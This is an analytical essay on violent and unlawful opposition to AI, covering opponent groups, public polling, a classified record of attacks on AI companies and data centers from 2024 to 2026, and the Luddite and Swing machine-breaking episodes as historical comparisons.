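# The Prospects and Consequences of Radical Backlash Against Advanced AI

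## What radical backlash is and who opposes AI

Radical backlash is opposition to a technology that uses unlawful means, from deliberate disruption to sabotage and violence. According to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a proposed data center, and left a note that read "no data centers." Prosecutors allege that four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

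Estimating how likely further attacks are takes more evidence than one bad week in April. Such estimates usually start with a base rate, which is how often attacks happened in a reference class (a set of comparable past cases), and then adjust for what is special about AI. The causes of attacks also matter, since many movements with furious members never hurt anybody. One possible cause is closed channels, where people with a grievance see no lawful way left to get redress.

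Backlash could also make AI itself safer or less safe. Judging this requires looking for a safety outcome, which is a change in the harm a technology does or in the rules and practices meant to limit that harm. If a developer gives up on one county and builds in the next, the only change may be who lives near the site.

### From lawful protest to violence

On October 5, 2026, a small group held up signs in front of New York City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The scene illustrated the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Demonstrations like this one, petitions, lawsuits, legal strikes and campaigns to unseat a councilman are all lawful protest, not radical backlash, however angry the people behind them are.

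Civil disobedience, the mildest form of radical backlash, is open, nonviolent lawbreaking by people who accept arrest. On February 22, 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney, members of the campaign group Stop AI chained shut the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down outside. A jury convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, in June 2026. The counts included trespassing, interfering with a business and refusing to disperse during a riot, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). The word "riot" comes from the charges, and it would be misleading to count this protest in the same category as a shooting.

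Sabotage means deliberate damage to property or services without intent to injure people. The Soufan Center, an American security research group, gives the example of the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in several US cities, which people have sabotaged on and off since the service began in San Francisco. Activists also stop these taxis by putting traffic cones on them, which is a borderline case because it interrupts the service but leaves the car intact.

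Political violence is force against people, or a credible threat of it, for a political end. The Indianapolis shooting fits this definition if the note means what it appears to mean. The San Francisco case shows why the political end is the hard part to establish. Prosecutors say the accused had written against AI companies and carried a list of executives' names. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis, and both accounts could be true. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing in July 2026, the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

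### Approving of violence and committing it

In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), two psychologists who study terrorism, separate radicalization of opinion, which is coming to approve of violence, from radicalization of action, which is coming to commit it. They draw each as a pyramid and reject the idea that people radicalize by climbing a single staircase. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people with no view on the cause. Above them are sympathizers, then people who think violence is justified, and at the top a few who feel a personal moral duty to take part in it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists, to those who carry out political violence and terrorism. A person's place in one pyramid does not reliably predict their place in the other.

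START's *Understanding political radicalization*, a summary by the terrorism research consortium to which McCauley and Moskalenko belonged, bases this on the observation that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. The figure needs some care because they developed the model largely on al-Qaeda-inspired terrorism, not on disputes over technology. It also makes more sense as "almost nobody" than as a rate to multiply by, since one in a hundred, applied to a belief that 100,000 people held, would predict 1,000 attackers.

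So a rise in violent posts about AI is not enough alone to predict a rise in attacks. Police who treated everyone who shares an attacker's opinions as a suspect would be wrong about nearly all of them.

### Three grievances

*Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) sorts two centuries of objections to machines into three kinds of grievance. Material grievances concern livelihood, because technology changes how people make things and so endangers particular trades. The standard example is the Luddites, skilled English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the early 19th century. Ontological grievances concern identity and belonging. People with these grievances see technology as an oppressive power that cuts them off from each other and from nature. Existential grievances are fears that technology endangers humanity's existence.

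Lubrano, a terrorism researcher, finds a particularly violent current inside the existential category, made up of people who have given up on regulating technology and want to bring down industrial society. They differ from others who fear for human survival in believing that technology and society have fused into one "megamachine" that nobody can reform. The same fear leads many people to take jobs in AI safety, some of them at the leading AI companies. Other kinds of grievance have also led to violence. The Luddites had a material grievance, and the note in Indianapolis was about a building.

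### Who the opponents are

The most widespread organized opposition is probably local. People who live near existing or proposed data centers complain of polluted water, higher electricity bills, constant noise and few jobs in return. They don't fit neatly into Lubrano's scheme, because a household with a higher bill has lost money but not a trade. They mostly want construction stopped and officials to listen. The Soufan Center cites a count by the research firm Data Center Watch of hundreds of local groups across 42 states by the end of 2025, and describes similar disputes in Malaysia, Chile, Finland and elsewhere. In Aragon, Spain, where Amazon and Microsoft have built data centers, residents seem angrier at their elected officials than at the companies. The same is true in Indianapolis, where residents have usually expressed their anger through elections. Organizers with the Black Church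 Coalition warned in April that Gibson and other councilors could expect a fight at election time, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

Workers who fear replacement are a much larger and looser group. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* summarizes polling by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly eight in ten US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and 6 percent expected it to increase the number. Where workers have organized, as when Hollywood writers went on strike over AI clauses, they have bargained over the terms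 on which employers use AI rather than trying to get rid of it.

A smaller set of campaigners worries about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of more powerful systems until developers can show that they are safe. It forbids its members to do anything illegal, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Stop AI goes further in both its demands and its tactics. Its interim leader told KALW (2025), a San Francisco radio station, that it is a nonviolent group seeking a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes the demand more broadly, as a ban on developing AI at all. Police have arrested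 several Stop AI members at blockades since 2024.

That makes Stop AI a radical flank, the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. A radical flank need not be violent, and both groups condemn violence. Both are small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting," and many who share the groups' fear prefer to work quietly in laboratories, ministries and think tanks. A few people have chosen tactics between those of the two groups. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a brief PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore.

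Finally, some small circles reject technology itself, and AI is only one of their targets. Lubrano describes three milieus that would normally be enemies. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as the tool of an elite that is building a "prison-society." Eco-extremists want revenge on behalf of nature and don't claim to be fighting for a better future. Eco-fascists believe that machines sever a race from its land. All three draw on Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber, whose manifesto called for the end of industrial society. Lubrano considers them dangerous but still a fringe. He warns against securitization, which means treating a political dispute as a matter for police and intelligence services, because a heavy-handed response could confirm what these groups say about the state.

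Even here, extreme aims do not entail violent means, so how much change people want and what they will do to get it should be measured separately. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points to Anti-Tech Revolution, a group that wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and nonviolent methods. By contrast, someone who apparently wanted to stop just one data center fired into an occupied house.

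These groups do not form a movement. According to Transformer, there is little cohesion between striking writers, communities fighting a data center and researchers writing about superintelligence, and some people on the safety side would like to keep it that way. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety work, told the publication that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by people who misunderstand the problem. He gave the example of data centers' water use, which many neighbors are angry about.

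### What the public thinks

Most Americans belong to none of these groups, but most are still uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults conducted on September 24–28, 2026. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. The "too fast" share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a nearly identical 63 percent for February, even though 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Offering a "not sure" option seems to reduce the "about right" and "too slow" shares more than the "too fast" share, though two polls seven months apart are not a clean test of that.

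Survey results on AI depend partly on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data, including only those that recruit respondents at random. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the size of the positive share varied. In June 2026, Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Of those surveyed, 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent felt both equally. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March, nearly everyone picked a side. In that poll, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent expected more good, which is nearly four times the positive share in Pew's survey.

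In September 2026, Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned and 35 percent said somewhat concerned. Roser reads the combined 73 percent as a majority who believe the risk exists. That is a fair reading, but the question is only about what AI "could potentially" do, and people can say they are somewhat concerned without much conviction. The result doesn't show that three quarters of the country agree with Stop AI's forecast, much less support its tactics.

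The trend in public concern is more useful for judging the risk of attacks. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, jumped to 52 percent in 2023, and has barely changed since. General concern had been level for about three years when the April attacks came, so it cannot explain their timing. Distrust of those in charge may matter more. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it. People who hold these views can still vote, sue and organize, but some may come to feel that those channels are closed.

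### Earlier movements for comparison

The dispute over AI is young, so it helps to compare it with older technology disputes that have run their course. The closest match for today's fear of replacement is the machine-breaking by English workers between 1811 and 1832. It also tests the idea that people turn to radical action when legitimate channels are closed, because the Luddites, as the Lowy Institute notes, first sought negotiation and regulation and broke machines after repeated failure. Nuclear power resembles AI in that neighbors fought over particular sites while a wider public feared catastrophe. The campaigns against genetically modified crops and animal laboratories are useful for studying sabotage, since some of their activists destroyed property for years. The comparison also includes small cells and lone attackers such as Kaczynski, because they can act without any movement's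 approval. This selection is biased toward destructive conflicts. Historians study these cases partly because somebody broke something, while technologies that people only complained about leave few records, so a base rate drawn only from the famous conflicts will be too high.

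## Counting the attacks on AI so far

Nobody keeps a complete list of attacks on AI. Lubrano (2026) notes in *War Against Technology* that no comprehensive database covers even anti-technology terrorism as a whole. Existing databases probably include many of the attacks under other labels, such as "anarchist" or "radical environmentalist." In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) cites Kaczynski, whom researchers have often classified as an environmentalist, and asks them to recode old cases.

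The labels depend on what each database is for. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism, sorts cases by the ideology behind them, such as white supremacy or militant anarchism. This is useful for tracking anarchists, but if an anarchist burned an AI company's office, someone searching the review for attacks on AI might never find the case.

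Terrorism researchers have begun to study AI as a distinct subject. In October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), which examines the anti-AI violence so far and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. But anyone who wants to check a count of the attacks still has to compile a record from news stories, court papers and attackers' statements, and decide which incidents to include.

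### Deciding what counts

Some databases count plots together with completed attacks. An earlier CSIS study, McCabe's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), reposted by the website The Republic of Agora (2025), uses a dataset of 750 American attacks and plots from January 1994 to July 2025. Including plots makes sense because a tip to the police may be all that separates a plot from an attack. But a plot usually becomes public only when somebody catches the plotters, so an increase in recorded plots may just reflect more police work.

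Threats are harder to count because there are so many. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) reported that online threats to sabotage data centers had multiplied over the previous year. A security executive quoted in Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* described "a clear uptick" in recent months, though he works for a company that sells protection. Neither gives a figure that could go into a count. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action rather than treat every hostile comment as planning. That seems sensible, although outsiders can rarely see most of those signs.

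Deciding whether an attack is related to AI also takes judgment. The record below treats data centers as AI targets because AI is driving so much of their construction. It therefore includes the shooting at Ron Gibson's house, although the note there was about data centers and didn't mention AI.

Motive is the least certain part of any such record. Some attackers publish a statement, some leave a few words at the scene, and some leave nothing. Counting only convictions would exclude cases still in court and those in which police never find a suspect. The record therefore includes claims of responsibility, messages left at the scene and prosecutors' allegations as evidence, with the allegations labeled as such.

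These decisions can be combined into three counts:

- The strict count includes only deliberate damage or force that somebody actually carried out, with AI or a data center as the main target and some evidence of why.
- The middle count adds credible threats, claimed damage that nobody has confirmed, and attacks in which AI was one named target among several.
- The broad count adds attacks on AI companies, AI-run machines and people connected with AI, whatever the reason. It also takes in less detailed threats, and attacks or plots by people who named technology in general as their enemy.

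A campaign, or one night's work by one group, counts once. Peaceful blockades and trespassing don't count at all.

### The record from 2024 to December 2026

The table lists each incident under the narrowest count it fits. The middle count also includes the strict cases, and the broad count includes every case.

| Date | Incident | Evidence of motive | Narrowest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Crowd burns a Waymo taxi in San Francisco | None | Broad |
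| March 2024 | Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, attacks Tesla's factory in Grünheide, Germany | Claim of responsibility; quarrel with Tesla | Broad |
| Spring 2025 | Anarchists attack Tesla dealerships in several European cities | Online call citing surveillance and environmental harm | Broad |
| May 2025 | Arson cuts power around Cannes, France | Statement naming the film festival and technology factories | Broad |
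| June 2025 | Crowds burn Waymo taxis in Los Angeles | Protests over immigration raids | Broad |
| 2025 | Arson cuts power at the Adlershof technology park, Berlin | Anarchist opposition to the technology industry | Broad |
| November 2025 | Arson at an Equinix AI campus under construction in Meudon, France | Statement citing surveillance and war | Strict |
| November 21, 2025 | Alleged threat keeps OpenAI staff indoors in San Francisco | Accounts from police, OpenAI and Stop AI | Middle |
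| January 2026 | Vulkangruppe cuts power in Berlin | Statement naming fossil fuels and AI data centers | Middle |
| April 3, 2026 | Police in Rome arrest a man over an alleged plot | Alleged wish to destroy technological society | Broad |
| April 6, 2026 | Shots at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis | Note at the scene | Strict |
| April 7, 2026 | Incendiary attack on a research site in Pisa, Italy | Statement on technology and war | Broad |
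| April 7, 2026 | Attacks on electrical sites near Bourges, France | Statement on technology and war | Broad |
| April 10, 2026 | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco | Alleged writings; defense disputes the charge | Strict |
| April 12, 2026 | Gunfire at Altman's home | None established | Broad |
| July 2026 | Activists claim damage to a Microsoft site in Amsterdam | Statement against the data center | Middle |
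| By August 2026 | Death threats to a township treasurer in Michigan | Dispute over a data center | Broad |
| By August 2026 | Death threats in a Kansas city | Dispute over a data center | Broad |
| September 2026 | Vandals ransack an AI institute in Montreal | Graffiti | Strict |
| November 2026 | Protesters enter a Microsoft site in Amsterdam; police report damage | Campaign against data center expansion | Strict |

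### The five strict cases

According to Lubrano, the anarchist cell that claimed the Meudon arson accused Equinix, a data center company, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide over its alleged work with makers of AI surveillance tools and weapons used in Gaza and at borders. The cell's deeper grievance may have been war, but it objected to particular uses of AI and set fire to an AI site.

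The case for counting the Indianapolis shooting as an attack on AI rests almost entirely on the note. Police told CBS News that they considered the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and that the FBI was helping, but in April they had not identified a suspect. Councilor Ron Gibson's child was in the house. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) described the shooting as the first time that widespread opposition to data centers in the county had turned violent. Gibson said he would keep supporting the data center.

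The firebombing of Altman's home is far better documented, and its meaning is more disputed. The attacker set an exterior gate alight, according to authorities cited by AP, and less than an hour later threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The accused has pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) separately accuses him of possessing an unregistered firearm and attempting to destroy property. In July, ABC7 San Francisco reported that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but that his lawyers were not seeking it for now.

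His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" (*Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). If a court agreed with her, the attack would stay in the strict count but might be reclassified from political violence to sabotage. A finding that psychosis rather than politics explained the attack would be a reason to remove it from the count. It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, but that call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

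In Montreal, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and vandalized a nearby AI company's building. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one slogan read "burn the data centers." Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions. Although the slogan calls for arson, the incident should be recorded as vandalism because that is what the group did.

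The most recent of the five incidents is the weakest example of an attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, Amsterdam police arrested between 150 and 200 people in early November 2026 on suspicion of trespassing at a Microsoft data center site. The protesters objected to the use of fossil fuel generators, and their coalition wanted AI data center expansion halted. Police said that some protesters had entered "with violence," and reported vandalism and suspected thefts, but most of the people arrested may have only walked onto the site. Without the damage, the protest would be a large act of civil disobedience and would not count as an attack.

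### Threats and unconfirmed damage

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside because it had information that a man formerly associated with Stop AI wanted to hurt employees. WIRED reported that police had received a 911 call about a man making threats near the offices, and that a voice on a police radio recording said he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it had expelled him that week for assaulting another member and had warned the police about him. But it said it knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team saw "no indication of active threat activity." The incident belongs in the middle count mainly because people who knew the man thought he might be dangerous, though someone else could reasonably leave it out.

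In July 2026, Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that usually practices nonviolent civil disobedience, claimed to have damaged a Microsoft data center under construction in Amsterdam. Wilkins (2026), in *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid*, notes that the physical effect is unknown. The group intended damage, so this was at least attempted sabotage, but its own press statement is poor evidence that the attempt worked.

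Threats to local officials are almost certainly undercounted. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes them as part of a nationwide pattern. The two cases in the table come from *Rising Tensions* (2026), a summary by the gadget site Gizchina that doesn't name the towns. A Michigan township treasurer reportedly resigned in tears after death threats over a proposed data center, and a Kansas city reportedly moved public comments online after receiving many such threats. Because so little is known about who sent the threats or whether anyone meant to act on them, the two cases appear only in the broad count.

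Arrests at such meetings should not be counted as attacks, because the count would then reflect how strictly councils run their meetings. By early August, police had arrested at least 37 people in 2026 for protesting against data centers, according to Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*. Most had been peaceful and had broken what Morales calls "petty rules." Police in the Kansas city arrested a teacher for clapping at a hearing, according to Gizchina.

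### Attacks on technology in general

The broad count includes two fires that may have had little to do with AI. The crowd that burned a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco in February 2024 was celebrating Lunar New Year and left no statement. People in Los Angeles burned several Waymos in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. Both fires are relevant to insuring robotaxis, but they provide little evidence about hostility to AI. The count also omits most of the taxi sabotage that The Soufan Center describes.

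European anarchists account for most of the other entries. Lubrano reports that the 2024 attack on Tesla's factory stopped production for several days, which the company said cost it several hundred million euros. The next spring, a call on anarchist blogs led to attacks on Tesla dealerships in cities including Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. Those attacks coincided with lawful protests against Elon Musk's work for the US government, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. The arson around Cannes affected about 160,000 homes, and the Adlershof fire cut power to tens of thousands of households for days.

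The line between the middle and broad counts is debatable here, because Tesla develops AI and a technology park may well contain AI companies. These cases go in the broad count because, by Lubrano's account, the attackers objected to technology companies and the system those companies serve. The attacks in Pisa and near Bourges, where anarchist cells denounced the connection between technology, research and war, also belong there. The 26-year-old whom police arrested in Rome allegedly wanted to destroy modern technological society and allegedly ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

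### Hard cases

The Berlin power cut of January 2026 is the hardest incident to classify. It left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity, and the Vulkangruppe presented it as resistance to both the fossil fuel industry and AI's data centers. Counting it as half an AI incident would make a guess look precise. According to Lubrano, the network has been active since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks, on targets including railways and power lines. It would probably have attacked something even without AI, and AI may have affected its justification more than its decision to attack. The incident fits the middle count because the attackers named AI data centers as a target, but it is weak evidence that AI is creating new attackers.

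Two days after the firebomb, shots hit Altman's home, but there is not enough evidence to call this a second attack by opponents of AI. Police arrested two people and seized three firearms, but ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shooting was deliberate. Police booked both people for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). The headline of Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) presents Altman as the target, but the story says that the police press release mentioned neither him nor a motive. Unless better evidence appears, the shooting belongs only in the broad count.

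The Zizians are a small group that grew out of Bay Area circles in which people discuss the dangers of AI. Prosecutors have charged people linked to the group over several killings, including those of a California landlord and a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* mentions the group at the start of a history of anti-tech extremism. All three counts exclude the killings because an interest in AI among the accused doesn't make a killing an attack on AI. The landlord had been in a long dispute with tenants from the group, the agent died in a shootout after a traffic stop, and neither worked on AI. The exclusion matters because published accounts of the 20 incidents in the table mention no deaths.

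Complaints about AI can also appear in attacks on other targets. The attackers of a San Diego mosque referred to "AI slop," a common insult for low-quality machine-made content. An alleged plot to attack a White House event with drones in June 2026 is a closer case, because the group was partly angry about data centers' use of water, according to Gizchina's account of court papers. Both cases are relevant to a study of violent people's complaints, but including them would inflate a count of attacks on AI.

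Some attacks and crimes fail the test because they involve the right sort of target but not the right sort of act or motive. Demonstrators in Kathmandu set fire to a data center in 2025, but The Soufan Center notes that it was not an AI facility, and the wider protests were about corruption and unemployment. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that a former OpenAI engineer faces a federal charge over an alleged recording device in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports that a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. Secret recording, if it happened, involves neither damage nor force, and the known facts do not suggest that opposition to AI was the motive.

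### How the choice of count changes the trend

| Year | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2026, to December 5 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 20 |

Between 2025 and 2026, attacks quadrupled by the strict count, tripled by the middle count and doubled by the broad one. The strict increase looks the most alarming only because it starts from a single attack, a fire in Meudon. If the arsonists had waited until January 2026, the strict count would have gone from zero to five, making a growth rate impossible to calculate.

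The rule that a campaign counts once also affects the increase from 2025 to 2026. If each city in the Tesla dealership campaign counted separately, the five that Lubrano names would raise the broad count for 2025 from 6 to 10. Counting the three places hit around Bourges separately would raise the 2026 count from 12 to 14. The broad count would then rise by 40 percent between the two years instead of doubling.

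Missing cases probably exaggerate the rise as well. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025), by the risk intelligence company RANE, said that "sporadic violent plots and a few low-level attacks" had already targeted AI infrastructure. The middle count includes no cases from before November 2025, so it presumably missed some of these. With three more cases in 2025, it would have risen from five to six instead of tripling. Reporters have also paid closer attention since the attack on Altman's home. Lubrano observes that most earlier attacks on AI targets attracted little notice, and a broken window that might have made only the local news in 2024 could now make international news.

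CSIS has already been in a similar dispute over left-wing violence in the United States. McCabe found that this violence had risen over the past decade from very low levels. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, replied that the analysis had "fatal analytic flaws" and risked feeding false narratives about political violence. The record of attacks on AI is even smaller, so its growth rates are even less reliable.

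Attacks probably increased in 2026, since every count points that way and two people's homes were attacked within a week. It is less clear whether they are still accelerating. Half of the year's broad count falls between April 3 and April 12. The strict count has two incidents in April, one in September and one in November. The last two involved damage to buildings, with no reported attack on a person.

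Which count to use depends on the purpose. An electricity company should use the broad count because it includes the largest disruptions, even where AI was barely a motive. The two attacks on homes in the strict count matter most for judging the risk to people who work on AI or approve its data centers, along with threats, which nobody has counted properly. The middle count is probably the best starting point for estimating how often opposition to AI leads to serious lawbreaking, provided the estimate allows for several missing cases.

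## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

English workers broke machines long before the Luddites. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, weavers in Spitalfields, London, spent four days in 1675 wrecking and burning new looms that they said let one man do the work of nearly twenty. Two later waves were much larger. From 1811, textile workers in the Midlands and the north attacked knitting frames, finishing machines and mills in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In 1830 and 1831, farm laborers across the south and east destroyed threshing machines in the name of another mythical leader, Captain Swing.

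### The Luddites

The main Luddite trades appealed to Parliament before they turned to breaking machines. In the late 1770s the framework knitters of the East Midlands, who made stockings on hand-powered frames, petitioned for a law to regulate their pay, but the Commons rejected it. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woolen cloth by raising and shearing its surface, spent years asking Parliament to enforce old statutes that protected their trade. Parliament instead suspended those statutes in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 also banned workers from forming unions to bargain over wages.

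Frame-breaking began in the villages around Nottingham in 1811. The knitters objected to employers who cut their rates, hired people without an apprenticeship and sold shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. They were not resisting a new invention, since the stocking frame was already more than two centuries old. Small bands broke these employers' frames at night and often spared others'. By February 1812 they had broken roughly a thousand frames.

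In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act, which made the offense punishable by death. Until then the maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. The knitters were still lobbying at the time. The Commons passed a bill that summer to curb abuses in their trade, but the Lords rejected it in July.

Machinery threatened the croppers more than the knitters, because a shearing frame could replace most of a cropper's skill. The croppers attacked small workshops first, then turned to the larger mills, whose owners had armed guards. On April 11, 1812, about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and the defenders fatally wounded two of them. On April 28, a few croppers ambushed and shot dead William Horsfall, a mill owner who had loudly denounced the Luddites. In Lancashire the same month, guards at a power-loom mill in Middleton killed several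 people in a crowd, and another crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton.

The campaign went from sabotage to political violence in about a year. The Act had already made frame-breaking punishable by death when Horsfall was murdered, but the threat of hanging didn't prevent his murder. The Act probably didn't provoke the murder either, because the croppers worked in a different trade and county from the knitters, and the deaths at Rawfolds are a more obvious motive.

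The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, a larger force than Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808 (Hobsbawm, *The machine breakers*, 1952). In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men convicted by a special court at York, three for Horsfall's murder and the rest for the attack on Rawfolds and for raids for arms and money. Smaller outbreaks continued, and *Machine-Breaking in England and France* dates the movement's end to 1817. It is uncertain how much the soldiers and hangings contributed to the decline. Griffin notes that the major episodes of machine-breaking coincided with financial crises and depressions, so better trade would probably have reduced the unrest too.

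### The Swing riots

Threshing, which separates grain from husks, was the farm laborer's winter job. Before mechanization, it supplied up to half of his winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. The machines also required less strength, so farmers could replace men with horses, women and boys.

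Laborers began objecting to threshing machines at different times. Griffin finds the first recorded threats in 1791 in Wimbledon, then a rural parish, after a farmer offered to thresh his neighbors' crops as well as his own. Elsewhere farmers used the machines for decades without any recorded collective opposition. By 1830 laborers had also suffered poor harvests, and enclosure had turned much of the common land, where the poor used to keep a cow or a few sheep, into private property.

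The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in November and had mostly ended by February 1831. Laborers burned barns and haystacks, demanded higher wages, extorted money and food, and sent threatening letters signed "Swing." In the second half of 1830 they attacked 514 threshing machines. Historians have listed about 2,800 incidents in all, but the list counts even a single anonymous letter as a "riot." As far as historians can tell, the rioters killed nobody.

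A new government of Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two main parties, took office in November 1830 and arrested about 2,000 people within a month. The courts passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of these and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

### Whether machines caused the riots

Caprettini and Voth, two economists, tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest or were merely targets of it. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in official farm surveys, and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes where they found at least one machine, compared with 13.6 percent of parishes where they found none.

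That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or some unrecorded feature of a parish may have attracted both machines and riots. The economists therefore needed something that affected whether a parish had machines but did not otherwise affect riots, and they chose soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils, so farmers on heavy clay had less reason to buy one. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and less than half as many riots. Before 1830 there was no such difference in unrest, which suggests that people on heavy soil were not simply less prone to it.

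Using only the variation in the number of machines that soil explains, Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra machine led to about 6.5 extra riots. This can't be literally true, because the roughly 600 machines in their data would then have caused more riots than happened. Most machines probably never appeared in a newspaper or survey, so each recorded machine represents several. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the sources recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large given that the average parish had 0.3 riots.

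I would put more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size.

For instance, a poor wheat harvest could have hurt the same parishes in the same year, and checking for earlier unrest would not reveal that.

Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centers. In the nearer half, where laborers could leave for work in a factory town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. The economists call both results suggestive. They come from simple correlations, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample.

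### How the riots spread

Machines help to explain where people rioted, but thousands of parishes without a recorded machine were near a parish that had already rioted. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) followed 10,335 parishes over 40 weeks. It compared each parish with itself from week to week, so that lasting differences in poverty or farming would not be mistaken for contagion. One riot within 10 kilometers raised the expected number of riots in a parish the following week by more than half the average.

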